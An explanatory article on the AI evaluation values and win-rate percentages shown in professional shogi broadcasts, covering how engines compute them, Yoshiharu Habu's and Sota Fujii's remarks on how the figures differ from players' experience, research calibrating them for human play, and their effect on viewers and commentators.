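# Yoshiharu Habu on AI evaluation scores in shogi broadcasts

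## What are the AI scores on a shogi broadcast, and how are they made?

Broadcasts of professional shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, include a running estimate of who is winning. A computer program analyses each new position, and the screen shows a percentage for each player and the program's top-ranked moves. Yoshiharu Habu, who has won 99 major titles, has talked about what viewers gain from these percentages and where the percentages differ from the players' own experience. He has said little on the subject, and his main remarks come from a conversation with the younger champion Sota Fujii on 4 January 2022, *対局というコミュニケーション* ("Playing a game as communication").

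Two shogi players share a nine-by-nine board with 40 pieces, and each tries to trap the other's king. *Fujii Sōta*, a profile on the website Nippon.com, describes the main difference from chess as the rule that players may put captured pieces back on the board as their own. Because of this move, called a drop, the board never empties, and a player can start an attack with pieces that were off the board a moment earlier. Games are also long. In the Meijin title match, each player has nine hours and a single game takes two days, according to Gakusei Shinbun's *The 82nd Meijin title match, Game 1* (2024).

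For most of that time an amateur cannot tell who is ahead. In the 2009 paper *Evaluation of Real-time Commentary Generated by Computer Shogi Program*, the computer scientist Tomoyuki Kaneko compared shogi with baseball. Someone who doesn't know the rules of baseball can still follow a match from the scoreboard, but even a spectator with some experience of playing shogi cannot judge who is ahead in a professional game.

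Habu turned professional in 1985, the third player to do so while in junior high school. In 1996, at 25, he held all seven of the then major titles. Business Insider Japan's *Shogi Master Yoshiharu Habu Reveals How Deep Learning Is Transforming the Game* (2020) recounts that in 2017 he became the first player to earn permanent status in all seven, and that he received the People's Honour Award the following February. He is also a former president of the Japan Shogi Association, the professional players' body.

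### From a position to a number

The program behind the display is an engine, which is software that analyses shogi positions and recommends moves. It also gives each position an evaluation value (*hyōkachi* in Japanese), a number showing how far ahead one side is. In Kaneko's system a pawn was worth 100 points, which gives a rough idea of the scale.

A shogi engine looks some moves ahead, stops, and scores the positions it has reached. Playing out every possible continuation would show the result for certain, but no computer can do that in a useful time. *将棋AIの進化と最前線* ("The evolution and front line of shogi AI"), by the engine developers 芝 and 野田, puts the number of positions this would take at 10^220, compared with 10^120 for chess. It likens looking ahead, called search, to what a player calls reading, and scoring, called evaluation, to a player's feel for the board as a whole.

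Their slides include a small example of how those distant scores determine the score of the current position. The first player has two possible moves, and the second player has three replies to each. The engine scores the resulting positions from the first player's side, giving 7, 3 and 5 after the first move and 2, 4 and 1 after the second. The second player will choose the reply that is worst for the first player, so the first move is worth 3 and the second is worth 1. The first player therefore picks the first move, and 3 becomes the evaluation value of the current position. A real search repeats this alternation of highest and lowest over many more moves, but it can skip some positions. Once the engine has calculated that the first move is worth 3 and found a reply to the second that scores 2, it can skip the remaining replies to the second, because their scores couldn't change the choice.

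So the number on the screen rates a later position that the players may never reach. The engine calculates it as if both players will find the moves the engine ranks first.

The scores at the far end come from a neural network. Engines that run on ordinary processors use a small network of a type that Yu Nasu introduced in 2018. Its input is 125,388 numbers encoding where each piece stands in relation to a king, and it is fast enough to score a huge number of positions. Other engines run a much larger network on graphics processors, which scores far fewer positions but scores each one more accurately. Developers generally consider the small-network engines stronger in the endgame and the large-network ones stronger in the opening. The large networks output a win rate directly, rather than points. The two scales are easy to convert between, so developers now train small networks on the large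 ones' win rates, converted to points.

### From a number to a percentage

An engine that counts in points needs one more step before its output can appear as a displayed win rate, the percentage for each player that viewers see. 上山 (2023), in *将棋AI* ("Shogi AI"), a magazine column on equipment for cable-television engineers, gives the usual formula, in which *v* is the evaluation value:

win rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−v/600))

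This is the logistic curve. A score of zero corresponds to a 50% chance of winning, and each additional 600 points multiplies the odds of winning by e, or about 2.7.

| Evaluation value | Win rate for the side ahead |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 54% |
| 300 | 62% |
| 600 | 73% |
| 1,200 | 88% |
| 2,000 | 97% |

The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. A gain of 100 points adds about four percentage points in an even game, but only half a percentage point for a player who is already 2,000 points ahead.

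The constant does not have to be 600. A larger one would move every percentage closer to 50. 上山 calls it the Ponanza constant, after the engine that beat the reigning Meijin in 2017. One way to find a suitable curve is to count game results, as Kaneko did for the engine GPS Shogi. He took 240,000 games from an online club, kept those in which at least one player was rated 1500 or more, grouped the positions by evaluation value and checked who won. This produced an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. In the opening, however, values within about 300 points of zero made little difference to the outcome, although the formula converts 300 points to 62%.

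When Kaneko repeated the exercise on some 40,000 mostly professional games, the curve was flatter, meaning that a lead of a given size predicted the winner less reliably. He thought the most likely reason was that the engine of the day was poor at evaluating professional positions. Either way, the right percentage for a given evaluation value depends on the engine and on who is playing. Between today's engines, even the starting position strongly favours the side moving first, which won 83.9% of the games in the final league of the 36th World Computer Shogi Championship in May 2026, according to Hiru News' *ai programmes dashing hopes of second move shogi players*.

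### Move 58

上山 applies the formula to a well-known position. On 28 June 2020 Fujii, then 17, played the titleholder, Akira Watanabe, in the second game of the Kisei title match, which Fujii went on to win. Fujii moved second in this game, and the position is from just before his move 58. 上山 gave it to Suisho 5, a free engine, on a PC. The engine's first choice was a gold general to the square 3-2, with an evaluation value of −378. Fujii instead dropped a silver general on 3-1, which the engine evaluated at −212, making it the engine's second-best move.

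上山's figures are from the first player's side no matter whose turn it is, so a negative value means that the second player, Fujii, is ahead. Dividing −378 by 600 gives −0.63, which the formula converts to a win rate of 35% for Watanabe and 65% for Fujii. After the silver drop, the rates are 41% for Watanabe and 59% for Fujii. If this analysis had been on the screen, viewers would have seen Fujii's win rate fall by six or seven points as he made the move.

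They did not see these numbers on the day. 上山 ran the analysis for a May 2023 article. 古作's *将棋AIの進化が公式戦の戦型選択に与えた影響*, a study of how engines have influenced professionals' choice of openings, placed the engine used in the strongest class at the end of 2022. According to one story, an engine ranked the silver drop first only after a much longer search. 上山's figures can't confirm or refute this because they record one moment in one search, so it is safer to treat the story as an anecdote. The effect it describes is real, though, and Kaneko's system recorded it.

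### From Twitter to television

Between 21 July and 2 October 2009, that system followed 27 games as their moves appeared online. It ran the positions through GPS Shogi, that year's computer champion, and posted the results on Twitter. It made 2,210 posts giving an evaluation value and the expected line of play, and another 449 comments in words on things like forced checkmates. The posts could also list other moves that came close to the engine's first choice. By October the account had more than 250 followers.

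About half of all moves changed the evaluation value by no more than 100 points, and four fifths by no more than 300. Kaneko then looked at the swings of over 1,000 points on a single move and excluded those with an uninteresting explanation, such as one player already winning easily, which left seven. In three of these, the professionals following the game in the press room saw the same turn of events. One was a game between Habu and Daisuke Katagami, where the value rose from 241 to 1,247 in the first player's favour after the second player dropped a pawn, and the official coverage reported Watanabe's comment that the matter was now clear.

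In the other four, GPS Shogi had not searched far enough. In one of them, the seventh game of the Oi title match on 29 September 2009, the first player made exactly the move the engine had forecast, yet the value went from 799 in his favour to 259 against him. Kaneko concluded that the search had only then found a series of checks that would remove the threat to the second player's king. In another game, the engine put the second player 854 points ahead based on a line that ended with that player's king open to immediate checkmate.

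A live score reflects only what the search has found so far, and a few more seconds or one more move on the board can overturn it. The player who has just moved may therefore not be at fault for such a jump, though a spectator will naturally blame them. Kaneko advised reading the values for several neighbouring moves together. Seven swings are too few to give an error rate, and GPS Shogi was far weaker than the engines that broadcasters use now, but those engines also have to stop searching at some point.

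By 2018, broadcasts of title matches showed evaluation values on screen. Radel (2018), in *Yoshiharu Habu and the A.I. Generation*, translated a Japanese documentary with live video of that year's Meijin match between Habu and Amahiko Sato. The values appear in the top corners of the screen. Here a plus sign marked the player with the advantage, and the narrator explained that a player above 2,000 could expect to win. In the first game, Habu moved his king to 3-8 on move 47, passing up a safer defence, and his value went from −660 to +580. With a constant of 600, that converts to a rise in his estimated chance of winning from 25% to 72%.

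The documentary presented this as Habu's judgement surpassing the machine's, and that reading has some merit. A player's own move should never raise his evaluation value, because the value is already based on him playing the best move available. If the value rose on the king move itself, as the narration implies, then the AI's search either before or after the move was wrong, and Habu did go on to win. If it rose only after Sato's reply, Sato may just have made a mistake.

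The streaming service ABEMA replaced the points with percentages. Its system, SHOGI AI, runs three engines on the same position at once, graphs the win rate and grades the players' moves. The company described it as the first in the industry to show the state of a game as a win rate, according to *企業・団体のAI導入事例* ("Cases of AI adoption by companies and organisations"), a digest of corporate announcements. Percentages suit watching fans, who follow professional shogi mainly as spectators, because they can be understood without knowing the points scale.

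In February 2021 ABEMA upgraded the system from 10 million to 40 million moves a second. The number of positions multiplies with every move the engine looks ahead, so even if each further move only doubled the work, the fourfold gain in speed would add just two moves. The same upgrade brought in an engine that won 60% of its games against Suisho, winner of the 2020 online computer championship. It also added a specialist engine for ranging-rook openings, in which a player shifts the rook sideways early in the game. Ordinary engines tend to score these openings low, as 古作 observes, so they can show a player as slightly worse off merely for choosing one.

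Using three engines offers some protection against the weaknesses of any one of them, but how much depends on how different they are. Kaneko compared GPS Shogi with Bonanza over six games that both had covered live. They predicted the same move about two thirds of the time, and their scores were within 400 points of each other in about four cases out of five. They clearly disagreed in only one game, in which a king had nearly advanced into enemy territory. Both engines had learned from game records in which kings seldom left their own territory, so neither was a reliable check on the other in that game.

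The public broadcaster NHK also adopted percentages, and by May 2023 上山 could cite its educational channel as an example of a broadcast that shows each player's win rate. Newspapers have done the same. 芝 and 野田 report that the *Asahi* and *Mainichi* also use 芝's engine in their YouTube shogi broadcasts.

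## What has Habu said about the percentages, and does the evidence support it?

When Habu and Fujii met in January 2022, the moderator, Yasumine Satake of the Japan Shogi Association, said that broadcasts now show a win rate calculated by AI and that one move can change it enough to startle people. Each player then answered twice.

Fujii, who spoke first, thought that calling the evaluation value a measure of how easy the position is for an AI to win was more accurate than saying, as people do, that it shows who stands better. He said the figure is not absolute, and that viewers should bear in mind that a human may find the position harder or easier to win.

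Habu answered that people feel fear and an AI does not. People dislike being in check and seeing enemy pieces close in, so even when the screen shows 80%, the game can feel much closer to the people playing it. He added that the AI may be close to correct on an absolute scale, but that its figure still differs somewhat from what humans feel.

Fujii then said that spectators can now enjoy shogi somewhat as they enjoy sport. Habu replied that a player at 90% can drop to 5%, or even 0%, by playing the second-best move just once. In his view, the players are competing on thin ice, and AI now shows this to viewers more vividly.

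Fujii's claim was about how easily a human wins, which game results can test. Habu's remark about 80% was about what players feel, and a player could feel that a game is close yet win nine such games in ten. So game results are evidence about Habu's remark only if how close a game feels roughly matches a player's real chances of winning. That seems a fair assumption for professionals, but none of the studies below asked players how close a game felt.

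His phrase about an absolute scale also needs explaining. With perfect play, every shogi position is a win for one side or a draw, so a perfect engine would never show 80%. An engine can correctly identify which player should win and still predict poorly what two humans will do.

Habu had voiced a similar reservation in 2020, when he told Business Insider Japan that the software's figures were probabilistic, not absolute, and that following its suggestions for more than a dozen moves had ended poorly quite a few times. He was talking about studying with software, though, not about broadcasts.

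He became president of the association in June 2023. No remark he made about the display as president has turned up, though he may have made one. In a December 2024 conversation with the mayor of Takatsuki, printed in the city magazine *たかつきDAYS* (2025), he talked about nerves in title matches and did not mention the percentages. Ichiyo Shimizu was president by 30 March 2026, according to the programme council papers of the Igo and Shogi Channel (2026).

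Habu's latest statement relevant to the question is a magazine piece of April 2026, *AIと未知* ("AI and the unknown"). He says that when an opponent leaves the lines a player has studied with AI, even an experienced professional becomes more likely to make mistakes. He compares it to being set down by helicopter 1,000 metres up a mountain and told to start climbing. He doesn't connect this with the percentages shown in broadcasts, but it suggests that 80% is probably safer for a player who is still in prepared territory than for one who has just left it.

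### How 90% can mean 56%

Habu has said that an 80% reading doesn't show what the players are going through, and that a 90% reading helps viewers appreciate it. The two remarks are consistent because the engine calculates its percentages as if both players will find its top-ranked moves.

Take an invented example. The screen shows a player at 90%, but this is an only-move position, where one move keeps the advantage and every other move loses it. Suppose that players of this strength find the move 60% of the time and otherwise fall to 5%. The practical chance of winning is then

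0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 5 = 56%.

So a game shown at 90% is close to even in practice, and it probably feels that way to the player. If the player has to find two such moves in a row, the practical chance of winning falls to about 36%, and with three it falls to about 23%. A viewer who sees 90% for three moves and then a sharp drop may blame the last move, even though the player was more likely to lose from the start.

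The example is simplified. The 90% and the 5% are engine figures too, and an opponent who suddenly stands at 95% also has to find good moves. Habu said only that a collapse can happen, and the second-best move is usually not a disaster. Fujii's silver drop in the 2020 Kisei match lowered his figure by only six or seven percentage points.

In this calculation, the player loses ground because the right move is hard to find, and fear plays no part. Habu named fear as the reason a game at 80% feels closer, but his remark about 90% points to difficulty. The idea that machines have an advantage because they are fearless was already familiar by then. An essay on the matches between professionals and programs in FIELDPLUS (2016) has a section headed "Does software feel no fear?" The two causes can be told apart, at least in principle, because a frightened player sees the right move but avoids it,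 whereas a player in a difficult position doesn't see it or can't tell that it works. Difficulty should also affect a weak engine, which has no fear.

### Adding the players' strength

Tatsuyoshi Ogawa and Kokolo Ikeda (2021), in *Value Function for a more accurate representation of the game situation*, tried to build a win rate that accounts for who is playing. They had noticed that the values shown on professional broadcasts sometimes differ from what players feel and from what actually happens. They also pointed out that an amateur who is short of time often wins more games from a slightly worse position where a few mistakes don't lose the game than from a better one where a single mistake does.

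Their data came from a published collection of games played on the online club Shogi Club 24. They kept only games between players rated within 50 points of each other, so that stronger players' comebacks wouldn't distort the results, and used positions from move 50 to move 199. This left about 6.86 million positions for training and 760,000 for testing. They trained a neural network to predict the winner, once from the board position alone and once with the players' average rating added.

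Overall, the rating hardly helped the network, which picked the winner in 70.00% of test positions without it and 70.05% with it. Ogawa and Ikeda had expected a larger difference. They gave one possible reason: beginners and experts reach different kinds of positions, so the position already shows roughly how strong the players are. The rating helped more late in long games, where it raised accuracy from 78.5% to 79.6% after move 169, though on only about 6,000 positions. Ogawa and Ikeda attributed this to the difficult, decisive moves that tend to come up near the end.

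They also compared the model's forecasts with actual play from two positions. Having people play out the same position a hundred times was impractical, so they used the engine Gikou 2, limited to looking one move ahead. From its results against another program, they estimated its strength at about 1850 on the club's scale. The strong engine Suisho 4 examined a billion positions for each evaluation, and they converted its evaluations into percentages with the usual formula.

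| First player's chance of winning | Suisho 4 | Model, players rated 1850 | Weak engine playing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 89% | 23% | 35 wins in 100 |
| Position 2 | 78% | 43% | 50 wins in 100 |

In position 1, the first player has a strong attacking force but a poorly protected king. A good attack should win, but a slow one gives the opponent time to counterattack. Suisho 4 could find the good attack, but the weak engine often couldn't. The model's forecast was off from the result by 12 points and Suisho 4's by 54.

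This is good evidence that a position can be winning for a strong engine and losing for a weaker player, but two positions are too few to show how often that happens. The method also doesn't suit the very end of a game, because an engine never misses a forced mate in these play-outs, but amateurs often do.

Ogawa and Ikeda also ran the model on the same positions at two ratings. In one position, a player in check could survive with the right reply, but a natural-looking king move led straight to checkmate. The model gave that player a 35% chance of winning if both sides were rated 500 and 63% if both were rated 1850. In another, the player was so far behind that the chance was 0.6% at both ratings. A broadcast shows one number for each position, and viewers can't tell from it whether the chance depends on the players' ratings.

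### An engine's 80% in human games

A later study, *Improving Accuracy of Win Rate Prediction for Human Players Using Selection Probability of Moves* (Ogawa, Hsueh and Ikeda, 2024), used far more games, about 720,000 from the online service Shogi Quest. It divided them into six groups by playing strength and checked the win rates from DLShogi, one of the large-network engines, against the results.

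DLShogi picked the winner more often than a network trained only on human games, by about 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points, but its win rates were much too confident. For the weakest group, a large share of them were below 10% or above 90%. Its forecasts scored about 0.7 on cross-entropy, a measure that penalises confident mistakes heavily, compared with 0.69 for answering 50% every time.

To correct this, they pulled every win rate towards 50% using a formula from Hiraoka (2024), *囲碁対局における推定勝率のキャリブレーション*, a study of what an engine's 80% in Go would be for humans. With the settings that worked best for the six groups, 80% from DLShogi becomes 63% to 66%, and 90% becomes 70% to 75%.

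These results fit both halves of Habu's remark about 80% rather well: the engine is good at judging who is ahead, but its percentage overstates the leader's chances. However, the players were amateurs, and the strongest group needed the smallest correction, so professionals might need even less. The researchers also used DLShogi's evaluation of each position without searching ahead, whereas a broadcast engine searches before it produces a number.

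In the same study, researchers applied the calculation from the 56% example to real games. For every legal move, they multiplied the probability that a human would play it by the win rate after that move, then added up the results. This made their predictions of the winner 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points more accurate. The small gain suggests that most positions are much less sharp than the example. However, the researchers looked only one move ahead, so their calculation would mostly miss the effect of several difficult moves in a row.

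### Fear or difficulty?

Ogawa and Ikeda's play-outs show that difficulty alone can produce the effect. An engine that looks one move ahead has no fear of being in check, yet it won only 35% of games from a position that Suisho 4 rated at 89%.

Fujita and Takeuchi (2024) compare humans and engines more directly in *Differences of Feature or Mean value loss between AI and Humans in Shogi*. They chose humans and engines of about the same strength, rated between 2,200 and 2,400 on the Shogi Club 24 scale, and used a strong engine to measure how many evaluation points each move lost.

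| Average loss per move | Humans | Engines |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 31 | 33 |
| Middle game | 71 | 61 |
| Endgame | 127 | 103 |

Humans and engines both make bigger mistakes as the game goes on. The average loss rises by 96 points for humans and by 70 for engines, so engines, which can't feel fear, show nearly three quarters of the human increase. Fear might account for some of the remaining 26 points, but so might tiredness or time pressure.

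If fear were important, humans would probably do especially badly when their king is under attack. There is a hint of this in the endgame, where humans lose 34% more than engines when they move their king, compared with 23% more over all moves. But the gap is larger, at 41%, when they put a pawn on a square that one enemy piece attacks, and Fujita and Takeuchi attribute the trouble with such squares to the complexity of the position. The data can't show whether a bad king move came from fear or miscalculation.

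The evidence that fear affects play is therefore mainly Habu's own testimony. In the Takatsuki conversation he also said that too much fighting spirit in a big match can make a player's efforts futile. After four decades as a professional, he can speak with authority about what players feel, but it is much harder for anyone to know how many games those feelings decide. A proper test would need positions where the right move is easy to calculate but looks dangerous, and none of these studies was designed to collect them.

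### The same board with different players

The starting position is a useful comparison because it is the same in every game. The engines' 83.9% win rate for the side moving first comes from a league of eight programs that each played all the others, according to the Asahi Shimbun. That makes 28 games, and the percentage corresponds to 23.5 points out of 28, with a draw counting as half a win. In so few games, chance alone could shift the win rate by ten percentage points or more.

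Professionals who move first have long won only about 52% or 53% of their games. The difference from the computer games is very large, even allowing for the small number of those games. Fear of the kind Habu described can hardly explain it, because nobody is in check on the first move. More likely, top engines hold on to a small advantage for the whole game, while humans lose it and win it back several times. A win rate that was accurate for engines would therefore be badly wrong for professionals.

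### A mate that neither player saw

On 5 August 2026 Fujii played Akihito Hirose for the right to challenge for the Oza title. Noboru Tamaru (田丸) describes the finish in *「控室から悲鳴が！」“AI級の藤井聡太”ですら…なぜ“19手詰め”を見落とすのか？*, an article on why even Fujii can overlook a 19-move mate. Hirose had used up his time and Fujii had four minutes left. Monitors in the room where other professionals were following the game showed that Fujii had a forced mate in 19 moves. That count includes both players' moves, so Fujii had to find ten.

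Fujii used all four minutes and put a gold general on 5-7, missing the mate. The professionals in the other room reportedly screamed. Tamaru gives no percentages, but an engine that has found a forced mate will show a win rate of about 100%. After more difficult fighting, the players began to repeat moves. Fujii broke off the repetition, and Hirose attacked, won the game, and later took the title.

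Fujii is probably the last player one would expect to miss a mate, since he had won the national championship for solving mate problems five times in a row by 2019. In the 2022 conversation Habu had marvelled that Fujii could tell at a glance when a position contained no mate. In this game that kind of judgement seems to have misled Fujii. Tamaru explains that a mate problem always has a solution, so the solver keeps looking, whereas in a game the player must first suspect that a mate is there. Fujii had few pieces in hand and Hirose's king seemed to have an escape route up the board, so the position felt like "no mate". The article's headline recalls a game in which Habu himself fell into a sudden mate.

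As far as anyone can tell, Fujii never saw the winning line, so fear doesn't explain why he didn't play it. But the game supports Habu's broader point about the gap between what the screen shows and what the players see. Fujii and Hirose went over the game together for about an hour afterwards, and neither mentioned the mate. Hirose learned that he had been in a losing position only when a reporter told him.

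## How do the scores change what viewers see and value?

Until the late 1980s, most people followed title matches by reading about them. 椎名's *IT 進展による新しいメディアと、将棋とファンとの関係性の変遷*, a study of how new media changed fans' relationship with shogi, quotes a writer's memory of the 1971 Meijin match. As a boy, he was too impatient to take the newspaper to his room, so he knelt on the concrete by the front door and read the moves there. Papers that didn't sponsor the match gave the result ten lines or so. The full reports were written for readers who played well enough to understand the moves, and descriptions of the players' behaviour or lunch were minor additions. 杉本佳奈's report on a 2022 exhibition of shogi literature mentions that novelists wrote some of these accounts.

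NHK began showing title matches by satellite in 1988, and from 1996 fans could follow some title games online, move by move. They saw the moves sooner, but most still needed a professional to tell them who was ahead. In a lecture on 20 January 2018, *人工知能について思うこと* ("Thoughts on artificial intelligence"), Kazuki Kimura, then a professional for 20 years, said that a commentator can say one side has the advantage but can't easily put into words how large it is. He added that some viewers don't even know the rules.

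Around 2013, the streaming service Niconico added the evaluation value to its commentary. Kimura said it helped because, if a pawn is worth about 150 points, even a novice can make sense of a lead of 900, and 9,999 means checkmate. He said viewers liked it very much.

### Watching shogi like a sport

In the 2022 conversation, Fujii treated the scores' effect on viewers as a major change, separate from AI's influence on players. He said spectators used to have no indicator of who was likely to win, which made shogi a little forbidding and hard to follow. Now they can, in a sense, enjoy it as they would a sport. Kaneko made a similar point in the comparison with baseball, saying that supporters can cheer together when their team scores.

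However, the comparison with sport is older than the scores. 椎名 quotes a 2007 book in which Akira Watanabe, later Fujii's opponent in the Kisei match, told weak players that they could enjoy watching shogi perfectly well and invited them to watch it as irresponsibly as they watch sport. In 2010 a shogi writers' club gave a prize to a newspaper's online coverage for pleasing "fans who watch". Such fans were therefore a recognised group before Niconico put scores on the screen, although the scores may have helped the group grow.

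椎名 attributes the growth mainly to smartphones and social media. Fans share jokes and nicknames for the players and find strangers who feel the same way. They then travel to ceremonies or eat at the restaurants that deliver players' lunches, which gives them more to post. Fujii's winning streak after his debut in December 2016 led television to focus on personal details too. Producers worried that technical analysis would drive viewers away, so they covered his meals, his childhood toys and the things he carried.

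This account draws on books, articles, official statistics and one Twitter poll from May 2018. Of the 191 respondents, 83% said they had become interested on their own and 17% said they had a shogi fan nearby. The respondents chose to take part and were all already on Twitter, so the poll is weak evidence about fans in general. 椎名 doesn't examine the evaluation value, so the study can't show how much of the growth is due to it.

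Mizuno (2023), in *将棋の「鑑賞」についての研究*, comes closer to the question. This four-page summary for a forum of young researchers is about the appreciation of shogi, with a focus on digitisation driven by shogi AI and on changes in the media. "Appreciation" translates *kanshō*, a word also used for looking at paintings or listening to music, and it covers more than knowing who is winning.

Fans certainly still care about things other than the scores. In *藤井聡太竜王が圧巻6連覇のウラで…4連敗を喫した27歳“着られなかった特製和服”の涙*, 千田 looked back at the shogi dramas of November 2026 in illustrations. Fujii had just won the Ryuo title for the sixth year running, but the headline gives equal space to a 27-year-old who lost four games in a row and wept over a specially made kimono he never got to wear.

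### A score that beginners can check

Nishihara, Takayama and colleagues (2018), in *Support Method for Beginners Understanding Shogi Games by Evaluating Battlefields*, called the assessments given by commentators and software almost incomprehensible to beginners, because those assessments include predictions of future positions. This may be compatible with Fujii's view, since a beginner can read "80%" and know who is ahead without being able to see why from the board.

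The group therefore built a display that uses only the current position. For each king, it subtracts the strength of the attack from the strength of the defence, and a gauge shows the difference between the two scores. For example, a player whose king scores 120 is ahead by 50 if the opponent's king scores 70. The display also marks squares where pieces may soon capture one another and shows which side has more pieces covering each square. A beginner can check all of this by looking at the board, but the method can't detect a forced mate that an engine would find by searching.

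In a small experiment described in *Enjoy Watching Japanese Chess Games like Football* (2018), participants thought aloud while watching games with this display. They asked more questions and offered more interpretations of the position. *Supporting Interface for Beginners Watching Japanese Chess Games* (Shimizu, Nishihara and Yamanishi, 2019) reports that they also watched for longer, and then describes a test of an extended version.

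The new version named the players' formations, highlighted moves that greatly changed the danger to a king, and showed a bar beside each captured piece that filled up as its return to the board approached. The bar's length depends on the turn when the player will drop the piece, so it works for finished games but not for live ones. Six people in their twenties who didn't know the rules took part, three using the new display and three the old one.

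| Average number of remarks per person | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 12 | 18 |
| Interpretations | 7.3 | 6 |
| Remarks about captured pieces, the value of moves or tactics | 0.6 | 6.3 |

One person in the new group asked 32 of its 54 questions. The other two asked 11 each, slightly fewer than the average with the old display. Shimizu and colleagues suspected that the extra items had confused people trying to interpret the position. The increase in the last row is less surprising, since people tend to talk about what is on the screen.

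Neither version of the display showed an engine's score, so the follow-up didn't test how such a score affects beginners. A direct test would give two groups the same game and commentary, show the win rate to only one, and then ask both what they understood and enjoyed. Neither 椎名 nor Nishihara's group ran such a test, so Fujii's claim that the score makes shogi easier to watch rests mostly on what players and broadcasters have seen. The claim is still very plausible, because the score gives spectators information that most of them can't work out for themselves.

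### What commentators are for

The score also took over part of the commentators' job. Kimura recalled how unpleasant it was to give an opinion as an invited expert and then hear that the software's assessment was different. Commentators became reluctant to say what they thought for fear of being corrected. The embarrassment faded after an engine beat the reigning Meijin in 2017, because nobody expected a human commentator to match an engine anymore.

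By January 2018, Kimura was hearing from viewers who now wanted to know what the commentator was thinking, not what the AI was thinking. This division of labour is reasonable because the engine is better at judging who is ahead, but a professional can explain which move a human would want to play and why it is frightening or hard to find. 佐々木 and 関 (2024), in *将棋解説文の構成要素を考慮した解説文生成手法の検討*, likewise say that the engine's numbers and expected moves entertain spectators but are not enough as commentary, and they are working on programs that produce explanations in words.

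Kimura also reported a complaint that a score suddenly appearing on screen can spoil the mood of a tense game when nobody can tell who will win. Some viewers found that it made the state of the game too obvious and therefore dull. He concluded that tastes differed and that people no longer assumed the score made a broadcast better, but he didn't conclude that broadcasters should remove it.

Habu's remark that a player at 90% can collapse after one second-best move is a partial reply, since a viewer who knows this has a reason to stay tense. The effect of the scores probably also depends on how someone watches. 椎名 cites an ABEMA producer who said in 2017 that long shogi games suit internet television because viewers switch channels so often. A person who drops in for ten minutes needs the score to make sense of the game, while someone who has watched since morning may prefer to wonder who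 is ahead.

### Judging players by the number

A more serious objection is that viewers may judge a move only by whether the percentage falls. This can mislead them, because a deliberate gamble looks the same on the screen as a blunder. Kimura's lecture shows why a losing player might gamble. If both sides keep playing the best move, the gap never closes, so the losing player may look for a move that the opponent hasn't considered. Kimura said that such moves are usually bad and that a correct reply can make the position hopeless, but that sometimes there is no better way to win.

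Players who are ahead also depart from the engine's choice. According to Kimura, most people choose a longer, clearer win over a quick, difficult one. Fujii's teacher, Masataka Sugimoto, offered a similar defence in Mitsubishi Electric's interview *Choose better, not best* (2025). He said many professionals trust their own judgement and choose "better" over the AI's "best", though he admitted this might just be professional pride.

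His admission is fair, because some of these moves are worse, however confident the player is in them. The fall in the percentage is useful evidence that a move was objectively inferior, but a commentator can often explain what the percentage can't show, which is whether the player misread the position or knowingly took a risk.

Viewers may also blame players for missing something that only an engine has found, such as the 19-move mate that Fujii missed in August 2026. 田丸's headline calls him "AI-class" and asks how even he could overlook it, which holds him to the engine's standard. The article then explains why strong players miss such mates, which is probably the best reply to the criticism. Fujii's 2022 caution that the score reflects how easily an AI would win is a more general reply.

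It is unclear how common such blame is. Neither Kimura in his lecture nor Fujii in the conversation described fans attacking a player over a missed engine move. The display could make spectators harsher, but these sources don't show that it has. Someone who knows how hard it is to see ten winning moves ahead might even admire a player more for usually managing it.

The last worry is that viewers will watch the number and stop trying to follow the reasoning. Kimura saw this happen to players who relied too much on software, and compared them to people who type on a phone and can't remember how to write a Chinese character by hand. He advised thinking first and using the software to check the answer. In his April 2026 piece, Habu similarly urged people to learn why a move is good and how one arrives at it, but he said he did not mean that AI weakens human thinking. He thought it might help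 someone who brings their own questions learn in six months what would otherwise take five years.

Both men were talking about people who study with AI. Many spectators, by contrast, could never follow a professional's calculations, so they lose little by relying on the score. Those who play shogi themselves can follow Kimura's advice while watching by choosing a move before they look at the engine's list.

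### Beauty over ten or twenty moves

Before Habu and Fujii discussed broadcasts, the moderator asked Habu what he had meant when he once said that he sometimes found AI games lacking in beauty. Habu answered that people's sense of beauty seems to depend on time, and that a series of moves is beautiful if it flows smoothly and consistently. He said an AI is very accurate, but it chooses the highest-rated move at each moment, so a run of ten or twenty moves can lack consistency and leave him unable to tell what the plan is. He thought that not being bound by its earlier moves was probably part of the AI's strength.

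Engines look ahead, so in that sense every move has a plan behind it. But an engine searches again after the next move and can switch to another line if it now scores slightly higher. A human who has spent an hour preparing an attack on the left will usually want to carry it through. Habu was describing how the games look to a person, and his description fits how engines work.

He did not apply this to the display, but it seems reasonable to do so. An evaluation value describes a single position, and the moves that led there hardly matter. If two players each make ten moves without lowering their win rate, their graphs are equally flat, even if one builds up a single attack and the other switches between three unrelated ideas. Habu would probably find only the first sequence beautiful, but a display that rewards accuracy cannot show the difference. It might even make the first player look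 worse if keeping to the plan lowers their win rate by a few percentage points.

A viewer who follows only the win rate will also miss *katachi-zukuri*, or "making the shape", the custom in which a player who knows the game is lost steers it towards a tidy, close-looking finish before resigning. The loser's win rate stays close to zero throughout, whatever he plays. 尾本惠市's essay *形造り* calls the custom the aesthetics of the loser. Kimura said that players regard pointless struggling in a lost position as bad manners and poor aesthetics, whereas the programs that played professionals kept throwing away pieces until they were mated.

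Habu added that people's sense of beauty will probably change as AI enters human life, so he couldn't say how such games would look in future, only that they felt wrong to him at present. Fujii agreed that players' sense of the game may change as they spend time with AI.

Signs of this appeared among players well before 2022. Kimura said that professionals had long felt they should build a solid castle around the king before attacking, but that within about a year they had learned from AI that attacking first was often better. They had begun to send their knights forward early, even though a knight can't retreat, and he wondered why nobody had thought of it before. He was impressed by moves his intuition would once have rejected, but he also feared that reliance on AI would leave players with less individuality. In a parallel from chess, 渡辺暁's *「チェス研究」序論* (2024) quotes Magnus Carlsen, the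 top-ranked player, on his experience with the program AlphaZero: "I have become a very different player in terms of style".

These are changes in how professionals play, and a player may adopt a move because it wins without finding it beautiful. Not everyone has followed the engines, either. 古作's study of official games from 2011 to 2022 covers both the strategies that professionals copied from engines and their continued use of the ranging rook, which engines rate poorly. Viewers' tastes may be changing too, but fans who have only watched shogi with a win rate on the screen have never had to judge a game without one.

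## What do the scores teach people about machine judgment?

A viewer sees a percentage and a list of recommended moves, but no reasons for either. In the 2020 Kisei game, a display would have given Fujii's silver drop a lower score without showing what was wrong with it. Viewers who hear a reason can test it against the board and perhaps disagree, but most can only accept or ignore a bare number.

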